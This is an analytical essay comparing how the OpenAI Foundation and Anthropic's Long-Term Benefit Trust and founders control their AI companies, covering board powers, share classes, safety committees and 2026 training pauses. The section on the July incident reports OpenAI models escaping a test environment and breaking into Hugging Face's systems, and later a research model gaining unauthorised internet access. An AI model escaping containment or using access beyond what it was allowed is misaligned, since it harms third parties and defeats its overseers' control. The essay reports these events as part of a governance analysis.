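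The restructuring closed on October 28, 2025, after OpenAI accepted a list of conditions. Two attorneys general had changed the control structure of one of the world's most valuable startups, despite Frazier's doubts about such officials as enforcers. But they had unusual leverage because OpenAI needed their consent to a single transaction, and supervising the company year after year is harder.

### What the Foundation may decide

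The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) describes all the powers below except the shareholders' right to remove directors, which Not For Private Gain found in the company's corporate filings.

| Decision | The Foundation's power |
|---|---|
| Appointing OpenAI Group's directors | Decides alone |
| Removing those directors | Can do so at any time, but a two-thirds vote of shareholders can also remove some |
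| Releasing a model | Its safety committee can require fixes or halt the release |
| Selling the company or its material assets | Can block |
| Changing the mission or the governance guidelines | Can block |
| Creating new shares that vote on directors | Can block, with exceptions for one existing class |
| Safety practices during development | Reviews them, with an approval right of unpublished scope |
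| Products, prices, budgets and the chief executive | No direct power; can only replace the directors who decide |

The Foundation's power over directors comes from Class N shares, which only it holds. Other shareholders can't appoint directors, and they can remove no more than a third of the board in any twelve months. Removal also requires a two-thirds vote. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, when the restructuring closed, the Foundation held 26% of the company, Microsoft roughly 27%, and employees and other investors the remaining 47%. If every share carries one vote on removal and the Foundation opposes it, holders of about 90% of the other shares must agree. Microsoft could then block removal by also voting against it, since the remaining shareholders held only 47%. Later share sales will have changed these percentages, and any fall in the Foundation's stake makes removal easier.

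On most matters, OpenAI Group's directors must weigh shareholders' interests alongside others, as the directors of any public benefit corporation must, but on safety and security they may consider only the mission. If three more months of testing would cost the company $3 billion in sales, an ordinary public benefit corporation's board could weigh that loss against the risk, but OpenAI's directors may not count it as a loss to shareholders.

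Directors can still justify commercial decisions by appealing to the mission of benefiting humanity. A director might argue that the $3 billion would pay for safety research, or that a delay would hand the lead to a less careful rival. A court would find it hard to tell whether the director sincerely held that view. The rule clearly covers a decision about releasing a model that can write computer viruses, but its full scope is unclear because OpenAI has not published its interpretation of "safety and security." Not For Private Gain criticizes the rule for not explicitly covering lobbying, where the company's financial interests may also conflict with its mission.

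The Safety and Security Committee applies this rule to particular models. It began in May 2024 as an advisory body, chaired by Taylor and including Altman, that had 90 days to make recommendations to the full board, according to OpenAI (2024). That September, Altman left the committee, Carnegie Mellon University computer scientist Zico Kolter became its chair, and the board set out its authority in an unpublished resolution. Under the memorandum, the committee can halt a release even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it. This discretion is likely to discourage managers' initiative more than a fixed list of tests would.

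Halting a release may also be easier than firing a chief executive. In 2023 the board needed the staff to work for a new chief executive, and they refused. A committee that withholds approval only needs staff not to launch a product. Employees could still quit in protest, and nothing in the 2025 agreements limits the pressures that brought Altman back, since none of those pressures depended on a shareholder vote.

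Outside enforcement again rests with the two attorneys general. The Foundation must give California 21 days' notice before it consents to a change of control, a change to the company's mission or a reduction of its own special rights, which gives the state time to sue but no veto. The Delaware attorney general legally represents the nonprofit's beneficiaries, who are in effect "all of humanity." Not For Private Gain argues that either state could act if the Foundation's directors failed to remove company directors who undermined the mission, or if the committee, for commercial reasons, allowed the release of a dangerous model.

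### A guardian that owns a quarter of the company

The Foundation fits the definition of a mission guardian less well than the old nonprofit did, because it now has a large financial interest. Its 26% stake was worth about $130 billion when the restructuring closed and close to $200 billion by September 2026. If a delay took $40 billion off the company's value, the Foundation would have about $10 billion less to give away. Its directors are not allowed to consider stockholders' interests in a safety decision, but the Foundation is itself one of the largest stockholders.

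The Foundation also holds a warrant, a right to receive more shares if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years. The further the price exceeds that level, the more shares the Foundation gets. Not For Private Gain raises the concern that this rewards speed where the public would prefer caution. The 15-year wait partly addresses this, since a company that causes a catastrophe in year five is unlikely to have grown tenfold by year fifteen. But the warrant pays nothing whether the company triples in value or collapses, so on its own it rewards gambles on very large success, although the Foundation's ordinary shares give it a reason to avoid a collapse.

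Other critics thought the stake was too small. According to Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz argued that a fair price for what the nonprofit gave up would have left it with more than half the shares, and OpenAI pointed to the warrant in its defense. More shares would have made the Foundation richer but given it no more say over appointments, which depend on the Class N shares alone. With more than a third of the votes, however, the Foundation could have blocked any attempt by other shareholders to remove a director.

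### Delays, pauses and the July incident

Kolter testified at the trial of Musk's lawsuit in May 2026 that the committee had twice "sort of formally requested a delay of models," according to Not For Private Gain (2026), which quotes the transcript. He said that in many other cases the committee had asked for more information before its final review, and that this had also delayed models. He reported no pushback from the company.

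This is the best public evidence that the committee affects releases. It doesn't show how much, because the dates, lengths and reasons for the delays remain unpublished. A three-month delay during a rival's launch would test whether the committee can impose a real loss on the company, whereas a three-day delay to finish a report would do little harm. Management's lack of pushback could mean that it respects the committee or that the committee never asked it to give up much. The count also leaves out any models that managers held back because they expected an objection. The requests for information may matter more than the two formal delays, since they give the committee knowledge it would otherwise lack.

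In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, an AI platform. Not For Private Gain asked whether the committee had known about similar earlier failures, and found no public answer. OpenAI has said that the committee is overseeing the investigation.

Employees had noticed unusual activity as early as May but did not understand it, so the committee may have heard nothing because management had not understood the problem. In that case, stronger legal powers would not have helped, and the committee needed people who could recognize the danger themselves. If managers understood the warnings and did not pass them on, the committee needed a firmer right to information. If they did pass them on and the committee let testing continue, its judgment is in question. Only OpenAI and the committee's members can say which happened.

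The incident also showed that the committee's best-known power, the right to halt releases, cannot prevent harm that a model does during testing. The committee oversees model development as well as deployment, and its approval right covers company actions "relating to safety and security," which might include a test or a training run. But the contract that defines this right is unpublished, so outsiders cannot tell whether the committee could have ordered the tests to stop.

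OpenAI did stop some of its work in the following months. On August 18, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, it cited the July incident and early evidence that a coming model, Astra, might reach the "critical" level for cyberattack ability in its Preparedness Framework, its policy for judging whether a model is safe to release. It paused some training and evaluation, and restarted its largest training run on August 28. From September 20 to October 1, it again paused training and evaluation of its most capable models after a research model gained limited access to the internet. It also held back GPT-6.1 Astra, according to *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). OpenAI has said the September pause hurt its competitive position, according to The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4*.

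These decisions show that OpenAI's managers will sometimes give up speed for safety, but crediting the decisions to nonprofit control is harder. In its November account, OpenAI describes the pauses as its own decisions and adds that its determinations "may be" reviewed by an internal advisory group and overseen by the committee. That wording leaves open whether the committee ordered the pauses, approved them or heard about them afterward. Management had other reasons to stop, including the damage to its reputation and an investigation by California. The threat of a veto may also have influenced the decisions.

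Not For Private Gain argues that the August pause was a sign of poor preparation as well as caution. The Preparedness Framework was supposed to set out safeguards for models at the critical level before any model reached it. When OpenAI classified Astra as critical, the framework had not changed since April 2025, and it still did not specify those safeguards or mention the committee's power to halt a release. Without an agreed standard, a committee has more formal discretion in judging a model, but it also depends more on management to explain which safeguards would be enough.

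### Two boards with nearly the same members

The Foundation's strongest legal power is to replace OpenAI Group's directors, but most of the people who hold that power are themselves OpenAI Group directors. As of fall 2026, nine of the Foundation's 11 board members also sat on the company's board, according to the *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical assessment published a year after the agreements. A majority of the Foundation's board is six, so even if both of the directors who serve only the Foundation wanted to remove someone from the company's board, they would need votes from four of that person's fellow company directors. The four directors who fired Altman in 2023 did not have to answer to a second board.

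OpenAI defends the overlap as a way to avoid "fragmented governance" and to advance the mission and commercial success together. This argument has some merit, because directors who help run a company learn more about it than outsiders do, which gives them more real authority. But they also share responsibility for the company's plans, and may find it hard to judge whether a strategy they approved as company directors serves the mission. The agreements require them to take yearly training on their separate duties, but the company's own compliance chief and outside lawyers provide it.

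The agreements are also meant to give the Foundation some directors who are both independent and informed. The chair of the safety committee may not sit on the company's board, but attends its meetings as an observer and receives the same papers as its directors. Both states also required that, within a year, a second director serve only the Foundation. On September 9, 2026, about seven weeks before the deadline, the Foundation appointed Paul Christiano. He had led alignment research at OpenAI until 2021 and later advised the US government on testing AI models. He joined the safety committee and became a non-voting observer on the company's board.

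Christiano seems unlikely to approve management's plans out of habit. On the day of the announcement, Christiano (2026) put the risk of a catastrophic loss of control over AI at about 4% in the next year and 15% over three years in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*. He wrote that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce that risk to an acceptable level, and he asked the public to judge OpenAI by behavior and results that outsiders can verify. His appointment gives the committee more technical knowledge of its own, which may strengthen its real authority more than another legal power would, but it barely changes the balance of votes on the full board.

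Commercial ties raise a further doubt about the other nine. David Vélez, who runs the digital bank Nubank, and Robin Vince, who runs the bank BNY, joined both boards in July 2026, and Vince became chair of the audit committee, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Expands Board With Fintech, Banking Leaders Ahead Of Potential IPO*. Not For Private Gain points out that both companies are important enough customers for OpenAI to feature them on its website. The memorandum requires a majority of the company's directors to be independent, but it lets the company's board decide whether a relationship compromises a director. A customer's chief executive wouldn't necessarily favor a hasty release, since a faulty model could hurt the customer too. Disputes over prices or contracts are more awkward, because the director has duties to both companies.

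### Who does the checking

Part-time directors can't examine a frontier model by themselves. Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the Foundation had any staff dedicated to overseeing the company, although it had hired people to make grants and run its operations. As of September 2026, the Foundation had no chief executive either. At the trial, a lawyer asked Taylor, who chairs both boards, whether the nonprofit had staff working on AI safety research. Taylor indicated that it did not. He described the nonprofit as a "grantmaking organization" and the company as the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety."

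Taylor's answer reasonably describes who does the research, and the nonprofit can oversee a laboratory without having its own. But if the company alone ensures safety, the committee can't independently tell when the company has failed to do so, and its right to halt a release depends on the judgment of the people it might overrule.

The Foundation could obtain oversight staff without a new law or agreement. The memorandum obliges the company to provide, free of charge, the staff, research access and technology that the Foundation reasonably needs for its mission. If the two disagree about what is reasonable, the Foundation's board decides. Any lack of oversight staff therefore reflects what the Foundation's directors have chosen to request. Nine of the eleven directors also sit on the board of the company that would receive the request.

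Outside testers could fill part of the gap. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that in November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with four independent evaluators, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, and promised them "deep access" to its internal models and systems. The committee could compare management's account with their public reports. But OpenAI chose the evaluators, and Goodfire's work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. An evaluator that answered directly to the committee would strengthen it more.

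### The critics' case and OpenAI's answer

Not For Private Gain regards the 2025 restructuring as a major loss for the public, because the nonprofit gave up its control of the business as a whole and its claim on profits above the caps. It considers the safety powers the most valuable thing the nonprofit kept. A year later, its main complaint is that nobody can see whether the Foundation uses them. It rates OpenAI as compliant or presumably compliant with most of the formal conditions, such as keeping the Class N shares and Kolter's role. It has stronger doubts about conditions that depend on conduct, especially the duties to put the mission first in safety decisions and to give the nonprofit adequate resources.

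Some of the criticism is about how OpenAI describes its mission more than about the nonprofit's powers. Mint pointed out that OpenAI dropped "safely" from the mission description on a tax form. The legal mission is the one in the nonprofit's certificate of incorporation, and the agreements keep that text in place. The deletion may reflect OpenAI's priorities, but it does not release directors from any duty.

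In *Built to benefit everyone*, OpenAI calls the result the strongest mission-focused governance in the industry. Its best evidence is the committee's uncontested delays, the two pauses and the appointment of a director who openly doubts the company's safety. None of these shows outsiders what happens when the committee and management disagree about something expensive. Critics cannot point to a documented case in which the committee wanted to stop a release and failed. Both sides are therefore relying on an incomplete record, and OpenAI could fill most of the gaps by publishing the committee's resolution, its contract with the company and a short account of each delay.

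The memorandum requires OpenAI Group to publish a report at least once a year on its progress toward the mission, so the first was due around the end of October 2026. None had appeared by September, and there was no sign of one by early December. The memorandum does not specify what the report must contain, so OpenAI could meet the requirement without mentioning the committee.

In mid-November 2026 Bonta, whose office had negotiated the memorandum, sued OpenAI on behalf of California, alleging that the July incident was one of 80 that showed a "loss of control" and a culture that puts growth ahead of safety, according to ITPro. If the court examines what the company's leaders knew about those incidents, it might establish more about the committee's role than a voluntary report would.

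### A stock market listing

OpenAI also plans to sell shares to the public. It had filed for a listing by mid-June 2026, according to Harvey's *42 States Subpoena OpenAI, Days After Its Trillion-Dollar IPO Filing* (2026). By November it was aiming to list in 2027, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026). The company lost $10.9 billion from operations in the third quarter of 2026, so it urgently needs investors' money.

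OpenAI could go public without ending nonprofit control. The Foundation could keep its Class N shares while the public bought ordinary ones, and OpenAI would need the Foundation's written approval to create most new classes of shares that can vote on directors. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to confirm that these rights, and the committee's contract, will survive a listing. The Foundation's board could also choose to give up the Class N shares. The attorneys general would then receive their 21 days' notice. With the board's current membership, nine of the people voting would also be directors of the company going public.

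Public shareholders would gain some leverage from a listing even if every special right survived. New shares would dilute the Foundation's stake and make it less able to resist a two-thirds vote to remove directors. Shareholders could also sue far more easily over how directors balance profit and mission, because listed companies have a lower ownership threshold for such suits. The mission-only rule would hinder a shareholder who sued over money lost on a halted release, but not one who sued over a costly pricing or research decision. Directors might therefore have a reason to describe more decisions as matters of safety and security, which would also put more decisions under the committee's authority.

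## A trust that elects the board, and founders who hold the other votes

Anthropic went public before OpenAI. It began trading on the Nasdaq on November 19, 2026, after selling $81.3 billion of shares at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion, according to Mint's *Anthropic is not a safe AI company?*. The buyers of those shares can't outvote Anthropic's seven founders, who control just over half the votes on general shareholder matters, including the election of three of the seven directors. The Long-Term Benefit Trust elects the other four, as Stokel-Walker (2026) explains in *As Anthropic Goes Public*.

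Anthropic's trust fits the definition of a mission guardian better than the OpenAI Foundation does, because it owns no stake that a delay could make less valuable. But it has fewer powers. The Foundation's safety committee can halt a model's release, while the trust has to work through the directors it appoints.

### Who holds which shares

NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* describes how Anthropic's prospectus divides the stock into classes to separate rights to profits from voting rights. The table leaves out Class E, which gives employees votes on a few special matters.

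| Class | Main holders | Votes | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, founders and other investors | One per share | Yes |
| N | Strategic business partners | None, unless the law requires one | Yes |
| F | Founder LLC, whose members are seven founders | 50.1% of the total on general matters | None |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of directors | None |

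Google and Amazon hold Class N shares, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. These give them less say in shareholder votes than Microsoft has at OpenAI. But Anthropic has agreed to spend $111 billion on Google's cloud services and $110 billion on Amazon's. In 2023, Microsoft's control over OpenAI's computing power mattered more than its lack of a board seat, and Anthropic also depends on its suppliers.

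The number of votes carried by the single Class F share adjusts so that it always equals 50.1% of the total, according to Libnanews, which examined the final prospectus. If the Class A shares carry 1,000 votes, the Class F share carries about 1,004, and if Anthropic doubles the number of Class A shares, that rises to about 2,008. The company can therefore keep selling stock to pay for computing power without weakening the founders' majority.

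The founders also own ordinary shares. After the listing, each held about 3.2% of the Class A stock, which carried another 1.6% of the total vote, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. If all seven vote these shares the same way as the Class F share, they cast about 61% of the votes.

The founders' share of the profits is much smaller than their share of the votes. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, owned about 2% of the company in August 2026, according to The Standard's *Anthropic prepares to give CEO Dario Amodei extra voting power*. If a delay reduced Anthropic's value by $10 billion, a founder with 2% would lose $200 million. The founders have pledged 80% of their equity to charity, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'*, so that founder would personally lose about $40 million. Having less of their own money at stake makes it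 easier for the founders to hold back a dangerous model, but also to pursue an unprofitable ambition.

Anthropic's first confidential draft of its prospectus had no founder share, according to The Legal 500's *The Growth Equity Docket, No. 7* (2026), and the company added one, Class F, in a later amendment. The trust kept its board seats, but Class F gave the founders control of the remaining seats and of general resolutions. Ordinary shareholders would otherwise have had that control after the listing.

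### If the founders disagree or leave

Founder LLC's members are Dario Amodei (the chief executive), his sister Daniela Amodei (the president and board chair), Tom Brown, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Christopher Olah. Each has one vote on how to use the Class F share, and most decisions need a simple majority. Any four of them can therefore direct all 50.1%, as Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* points out. Benjamin Mann, whom many people also call a co-founder, is not a member.

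If the members can't reach a majority, the votes of the Class F share generally follow those of the Class A shares. Seven members can't tie if they all vote yes or no, but if one founder left, the other six could split three to three over a candidate for the board. If the Class A holders favored the candidate by 55% to 45%, the Class F votes would divide the same way and the candidate would win. Each camp would have to seek support from outside investors, which gives the founders a strong reason to settle their differences in private.

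Founder control has no expiry date, but if fewer than three eligible founders remain for 90 consecutive days, a 450-day transition begins. At the end of the transition, Anthropic takes back the Class F share without paying for it. The founders' majority could therefore last about a year and a half after the departure that triggered the rule. Dissolving Founder LLC can also end founder control.

After that, Class A shareholders would elect the directors whom the trust does not choose, and would decide general matters. They still could not change the board quickly. The Standard reports that the directors would then serve staggered three-year terms, which the founders' votes make unnecessary for now. The trust would keep its majority of the seats. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that the prospectus gives the trustees no authority over daily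 management or strategy. Mowshowitz therefore goes too far in expecting the trust to run Anthropic at that point, if he means day-to-day management.

### Replacing the chief executive

In 2023 an Anthropic spokesperson said the trust could not remove the chief executive, the president or any other employee, according to TheWrap's *After OpenAI's Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity*. The trustees still cannot do so directly, but the trust can appoint four directors, which is enough to dismiss a chief executive.

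If all four directors elected by the trust wanted to dismiss Amodei, the founders could not prevent it, because their 50.1% elects only the other three directors. If one of the four sided with those three, the dismissal would fail. The trustees could replace that director and try again, but by then Amodei and the staff would probably know what the trustees intended.

According to TIME, Brian Israel, then Anthropic's general counsel, assured worried investors in November 2023 that OpenAI's crisis could not happen at Anthropic. One difference was that OpenAI's directors had no duty to increase profits for shareholders, while Anthropic's must take shareholders' interests into account. Gillian Hadfield, a law professor who had spoken with Anthropic while it designed the trust, told TheWrap that a similar crisis was possible there. Her view is more convincing, because the pressure that brought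 Altman back did not come from shareholder votes. Anthropic's founders lead its work on computing, science and interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model). If they threatened to leave together, the board would have as much trouble replacing them as OpenAI's board had replacing Altman.

However, founders who walked out would risk losing their voting control, whereas OpenAI's employees had no votes to lose. Mowshowitz reads the rules to mean that the founders' control ends once enough of them leave. On that reading, a walkout by five of the seven would start a 540-day countdown on the Class F share. A crisis as short as OpenAI's, which lasted five days, would be over long before the countdown ended.

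### Selling the company

A merger normally needs approval from both the board and the shareholders. At Anthropic, the trust's appointees can block it on the board, and the founders can block it in the shareholder vote. The prospectus warns investors that the structure could make an unwanted merger or tender offer harder, according to UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights*. A bidder who bought every Class A share, including the founders' own, would have 49.9% of the general vote and no power over the trust's four seats.

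This share structure stops disappointed investors from replacing directors who refuse a high bid, which public benefit status alone would not do. A hostile buyer would have to win over both the founders and the trust's appointees.

The trust has no vote of its own on a merger, so it cannot vote down a sale that the founders want. When Anthropic announced the trust, it said the trust's shares entitle it to notice of actions that could significantly alter the company. If the directors the trust elected supported a bad sale, early notice would give the trustees time to remove them before the board approved it, but notice the day before the board meeting would be of little use.

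### Delaying a model

Stokel-Walker reports that the prospectus doesn't make clear who has the last word on releasing a dangerous model. Kevin Frazier, a legal scholar, told him that he didn't think he had seen any explicit requirement to defer to the board. Under ordinary company law, the executives decide unless the board steps in.

As of October 2026, the members of the board's safety and risk committee were Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former finance chief of Microsoft and General Motors who served in the first Trump White House. They can question management's plans and raise concerns with the other directors.

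Suppose Anthropic plans to launch a model in ten days and the trustees think its tests are inadequate. They can urge the directors to intervene. If the directors refuse, the trustees can remove them, but the model would probably launch before the trustees found replacements and the new directors learned enough about it to justify a delay. The threat of removal is more useful over months, because a director who wants to stay on the board has a reason to ask about testing well before a launch. Anthropic described this as the trust's purpose. It expected the trust to focus on extreme, long-range risks and make sure that leaders had incentives to evaluate models carefully, not to intervene in ordinary commercial strategy.

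In Aghion and Tirole's terms, Anthropic's managers have a great deal of real authority. A research chief there has less reason to fear a sudden veto than a counterpart at OpenAI, and so has more reason to look for new products. The arrangement protects managers' initiative well, but it is a weak safeguard if the danger appears late or the managers want to take the risk.

The founders influence the decision on such a delay because several of them are the executives who make it. Their votes have no direct role, since shareholders can't give executives orders.

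### Changing the trust

Anthropic created the trust with "failsafe" provisions that let large majorities of shareholders change the trust and its powers without the trustees' consent. In *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* (2024), Zach Stein-Perlman, a critic of AI companies' safety practices, argued that these provisions might leave the trust unable to do anything shareholders strongly opposed. Outsiders could not check this because Anthropic had not published the trust agreement.

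Removing the trust's powers reportedly required 85% of the voting shares. If so, holders of a little over 15% could block it. Just before the listing, the seven founders together held about a quarter of the Class A stock. If they had a similar share of the votes under the older rules, they could have stopped investors from removing the trust's powers, so the trust would have been reasonably safe as long as the founders wanted to keep it.

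Anthropic responds to this kind of criticism by saying that the trust is an experiment, and that few people get such a design right on the first attempt. It developed the structure with John Morley of Yale Law School and other lawyers. The failsafe lets shareholders correct the design and guards against serious mistakes by the trustees. Anthropic planned to raise the required majorities as the trust gained power, so that the trust would be hardest to undo when the stakes were highest.

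An escape clause is sensible because five trustees who choose their own successors could drift away from the mission or damage the company through poor judgment, and no election would remove them. But it matters who can use the clause. Requiring founders, employees and outside investors all to agree would protect the company from bad trustees without letting any one group dismiss good ones.

The listing seems to have made the founders and employees more important. Stokel-Walker describes the structure as very hard to change because several parties must agree. Mowshowitz concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. Both accounts can be right if the founders and employees are the parties who must agree. The 85% rule may not have survived in its old form, because it predates the current share classes.

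If Mowshowitz is right, Anthropic's founders and staff could overrule the trust by a formal vote. The same kinds of people defeated OpenAI's board in 2023, but Altman's supporters had to threaten to resign. A vote may be less chaotic, but it leaves the trust weakest when the company's leaders and workforce are united against it. The trust is better protected against outside investors.

The trust would still have some defenses. Delaware law ordinarily requires a company's board to propose a charter amendment before shareholders vote on it, and the trust elects a majority of the board. Unless the failsafe bypasses that step, the founders would need at least one of the trust's appointees to support a proposal to weaken the trust. The trustees could remove a director who seemed likely to do so, so the outcome would depend on which side acted first.

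### How independent are the trustees?

The trustees have no financial interest in Anthropic, which removes the most obvious conflict of interest, but they can still depend on the company for information or have personal ties to its leaders. Anthropic's board chose the first five trustees after a year-long search. Trustees serve one-year terms and elect their successors. This keeps investors out of the selection, but the board's original picks or their successors have chosen every later trustee. A trustee who disagrees with the others could lose the position within a year.

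Frazier called choosing five people to make such consequential decisions "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals." He thought the founders' role in choosing the first trustees could help preserve the mission or make the trustees less independent. People who share the founders' views on AI risk may be more committed to the mission than a random group of business leaders, but they may also be too ready to believe that the founders are the right people to pursue it.

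The first trustees had backgrounds in policy, global health and AI safety. They included Jason Matheny, who ran the research organization RAND, and Paul Christiano, who now sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board. The directors appointed more recently come mostly from business. A critical post summarized in *What could be more topical on the EAF* complains that at least one director the trust appointed had no visible focus on catastrophic risk, and calls the trust and board weak and influenced by investors. Mowshowitz more mildly describes the trust as a good governance body but not an AI safety body.

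A business background can still be relevant. Narasimhan runs a company that cannot sell a drug until regulators accept its trial results, so he probably knows a good deal about delaying a valuable product because of safety data. But neither he nor Liddell has Christiano's experience with AI models, and a safety committee that can't interpret a technical result has to rely on the people who produced it.

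The trust was also slow to use its main power. In late 2023 it could already fill one of the board's five seats, but it did not appoint Jay Kreps, a software executive, until May 2024. It added Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix, a year later and Narasimhan in April 2026. Anthropic had allowed four years for the trust to gain a majority, and the most innocent explanation for the delay is that the trustees wanted excellent candidates and saw no emergency. But while a seat is empty, the trust has one fewer person on the board who can ask questions and read internal reports.

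These appointments are the clearest public evidence that the trustees have influenced the company. According to Popular AI, the trustees also advise the company. Kolter testified that OpenAI's committee twice asked for a delay, but there is no comparable public account of the trustees' advice, so it is unclear whether that advice has changed important decisions at Anthropic.

Management also helps choose directors. Because the trust elects most of the board, Nasdaq treats Anthropic as a "controlled company" and exempts it from the usual requirement for an independent nominating and governance committee. Anthropic has used that exemption to put its president, Daniela Amodei, on the committee. She therefore helps oversee the governance of a board that supervises her and her brother, though the trust still has the final say over its own seats.

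### Founders without a trust

At SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, supervoting shares give Elon Musk far more power than an ordinary shareholder. At Meta, Mark Zuckerberg holds about 60% of the votes, also through supervoting shares, according to The Standard. At Alphabet, the parent of Google and Google DeepMind, co-founders Larry Page and Sergey Brin hold most of the votes through shares with ten votes each, although they own much less of the company.

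Anthropic's founders have a similar gap between votes and profits. They can cast about 61% of the general votes, but together they owned about 14% of the company if each of the other six had about as large a stake as Dario Amodei did in August. Their majority elects only three of Anthropic's seven directors, however, while Zuckerberg's elects Meta's whole board. If Meta's directors tried to stop the release of a model that Zuckerberg considered safe, he could replace them all. The founders could not vote out the other four Anthropic directors for opposing Amodei.

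The founders' power also has a different legal basis. Zuckerberg's votes come with shares that he owns, so he would lose control if he sold enough of them. The Meta restructuring now disputed in court would avoid this by giving shareholders one new nonvoting share for each share they hold, according to The Legal 500.

Anthropic's founders don't need a plan like that. Founder LLC holds the votes of the Class F share, and its power doesn't depend on how much stock its members own, so each founder could give away an entire fortune without losing any control. But no founder holds this power alone or can leave a personal majority to an heir. Amodei has to persuade at least three colleagues to settle a dispute, whereas Musk can settle one at SpaceX on his own.

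Where there is no trust, a founder with voting control can stop an alarming model quickly, without waiting for a committee, and investors can do little to prevent it. But the same founder can also ignore warnings for years. According to The Straits Times, Meta agreed in August 2026 to pay up to $18 billion to resolve concerns about children's safety, after years of resisting shareholder activists who had tried to raise the subject at annual meetings. Shareholders with more votes might have forced an earlier change, although many might have preferred the profits.

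### What happens to companies with supervoting shares

Dual-class companies have high-vote and low-vote shares, so insiders' share of the votes can differ from their share of the profits, and researchers can study the two separately. *Extreme Governance* (Gompers, Ishii and Metrick, 2010) examined American dual-class companies, where insiders held on average about 60% of the votes and 40% of the cash-flow rights, meaning claims on profits. A company's value tended to rise with insiders' share of the cash-flow rights and fall with their share of the votes.

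Those results alone don't prove that extra votes lower a company's value, because founders may be most eager to keep control of companies that investors already distrust. The researchers therefore also used outside factors that predicted whether a company would adopt two classes of shares. These estimates were similar but less certain, so they support the concern about excess votes but don't prove it.

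*Agency Problems at Dual-Class Companies* (Masulis, Wang and Xie, 2009) suggests how the losses might arise. It found that as the gap between insiders' share of votes and their share of profits grew, chief executives received higher pay and managers more often made acquisitions that reduced shareholder value. Protection from shareholders may lead managers to start more projects, including useful ones, as its defenders argue, but some projects benefit the managers at investors' expense.

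The age of the company also seems to matter. Cremers, Lauterbach and Pajuste followed dual-class companies over time and found that these companies tended to be worth more than comparable ones when they listed, but that the advantage faded in later years. A founder's knowledge may be most valuable while a business is young. The finding supports a time limit on extra votes, but Anthropic's charter has no such limit. Its rule ends founder control only when most founders have gone, even if the remaining three stopped being good judges of the technology years earlier.

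*Misalignment Under the Radar* (2024) cites evidence that institutional investors put less money into dual-class companies than into otherwise similar ones, and that they invest more when a company merges its share classes. It also cites an earlier study that found companies with both dual-class shares and a staggered board earned lower returns than benchmark stock indices. The paper lists several ways to separate votes from ownership without ordinary supervoting shares, including votes that depend on the holder's identity. The Class F share resembles the identity-based kind, although Anthropic disclosed it openly and investors still bought $81.3 billion of stock.

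Most of this research measures benefits to shareholders, so it can't show whether founder control makes AI safer. If Anthropic's founders gave up $20 billion in revenue to avoid a serious accident, a study of share prices might count the decision as a cost of excessive voting power, even if the public gained far more than investors lost. Public benefit is a less plausible defense against the findings on pay and acquisitions, because a chief executive's larger salary does nothing for the public.

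The seven founders also make Anthropic an unusual case. None of them controls the company alone, and their pledges to give money away reduce their personal gain from a higher share price. But they can still value status, influence or being first to build a powerful system. Economists call these private benefits, and the founders can keep all of them while giving money away.

### The pause decisions of 2026

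In February 2026 Anthropic revised its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how it manages risks as its models become more capable. It dropped a commitment to pause development unilaterally if adequate safety measures were not in place. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute said the company was giving up a "veneer of safety" and had always given too little attention to the harm current AI systems cause. Critics who worry more about future systems valued the old commitment because it would have applied even if rivals kept going.

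The founders' special share didn't exist yet, so it can't explain this decision. The trust existed, but it had not yet appointed Narasimhan and had no formal veto over the policy. No public evidence shows that the trustees resisted the change. They may have objected in private, or agreed that stopping alone would only let less careful companies take the lead.

Control of Anthropic became more important when the company removed its written commitment to pause. Such a commitment leaves executives less to decide when its conditions are met. Without it, a pause depended on the judgment of the executives and, if necessary, the board. In Hart's terms, the company moved the decision from something like a contract to the holders of residual control rights.

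Nathan Calvin, of the advocacy group Encode, published a list of criticisms of Anthropic's record that included the February revision, the company's heavy spending on speeding up AI research, and a draft bill that would have overridden parts of state law. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* recounts Dario Amodei's reply in October, which listed choices that he said had been costly for the company, including delaying the Mythos model, applying strict filters against biological misuse, and refusing to sell to companies based in China. Mowshowitz agrees that these choices had substantial costs. If so, Anthropic was sometimes willing to give up revenue before the founders had their special votes.

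On November 18, the day before trading began, the nonprofit Center for AI Safety published a statement titled "MisAnthropic." It said that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company" and accused the company of using a reputation for safety to win trust while retreating from its commitments. The Center also alleged that Anthropic had tried to weaken AI bills in California and New York. The economist Oliver Hart signed the statement, as did people who want AI development to slow down and people who want it to speed up.

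Anthropic had already faced a similar charge from a departing researcher, who accused it of "gambling with our lives." A spokesperson replied in September that the company had "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry," according to City AM's *Anthropic touts 'strongest safeguards' as AI warning dogs IPO push*. The company pointed to its tests for dangerous abilities and to its scaling policy. The tests are evidence of effort, but the policy is a weaker defense after its revision, because critics' main complaint is that it no longer requires the company to stop.

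On November 30, Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model. The delay would last at least six weeks, until January, so that the company could improve security and alignment. Amodei said no incident had prompted it. A month earlier, Mowshowitz had concluded from the prospectus that Anthropic would not slow down unless the whole industry did, but the company was now slowing down to a limited extent without an industry-wide agreement.

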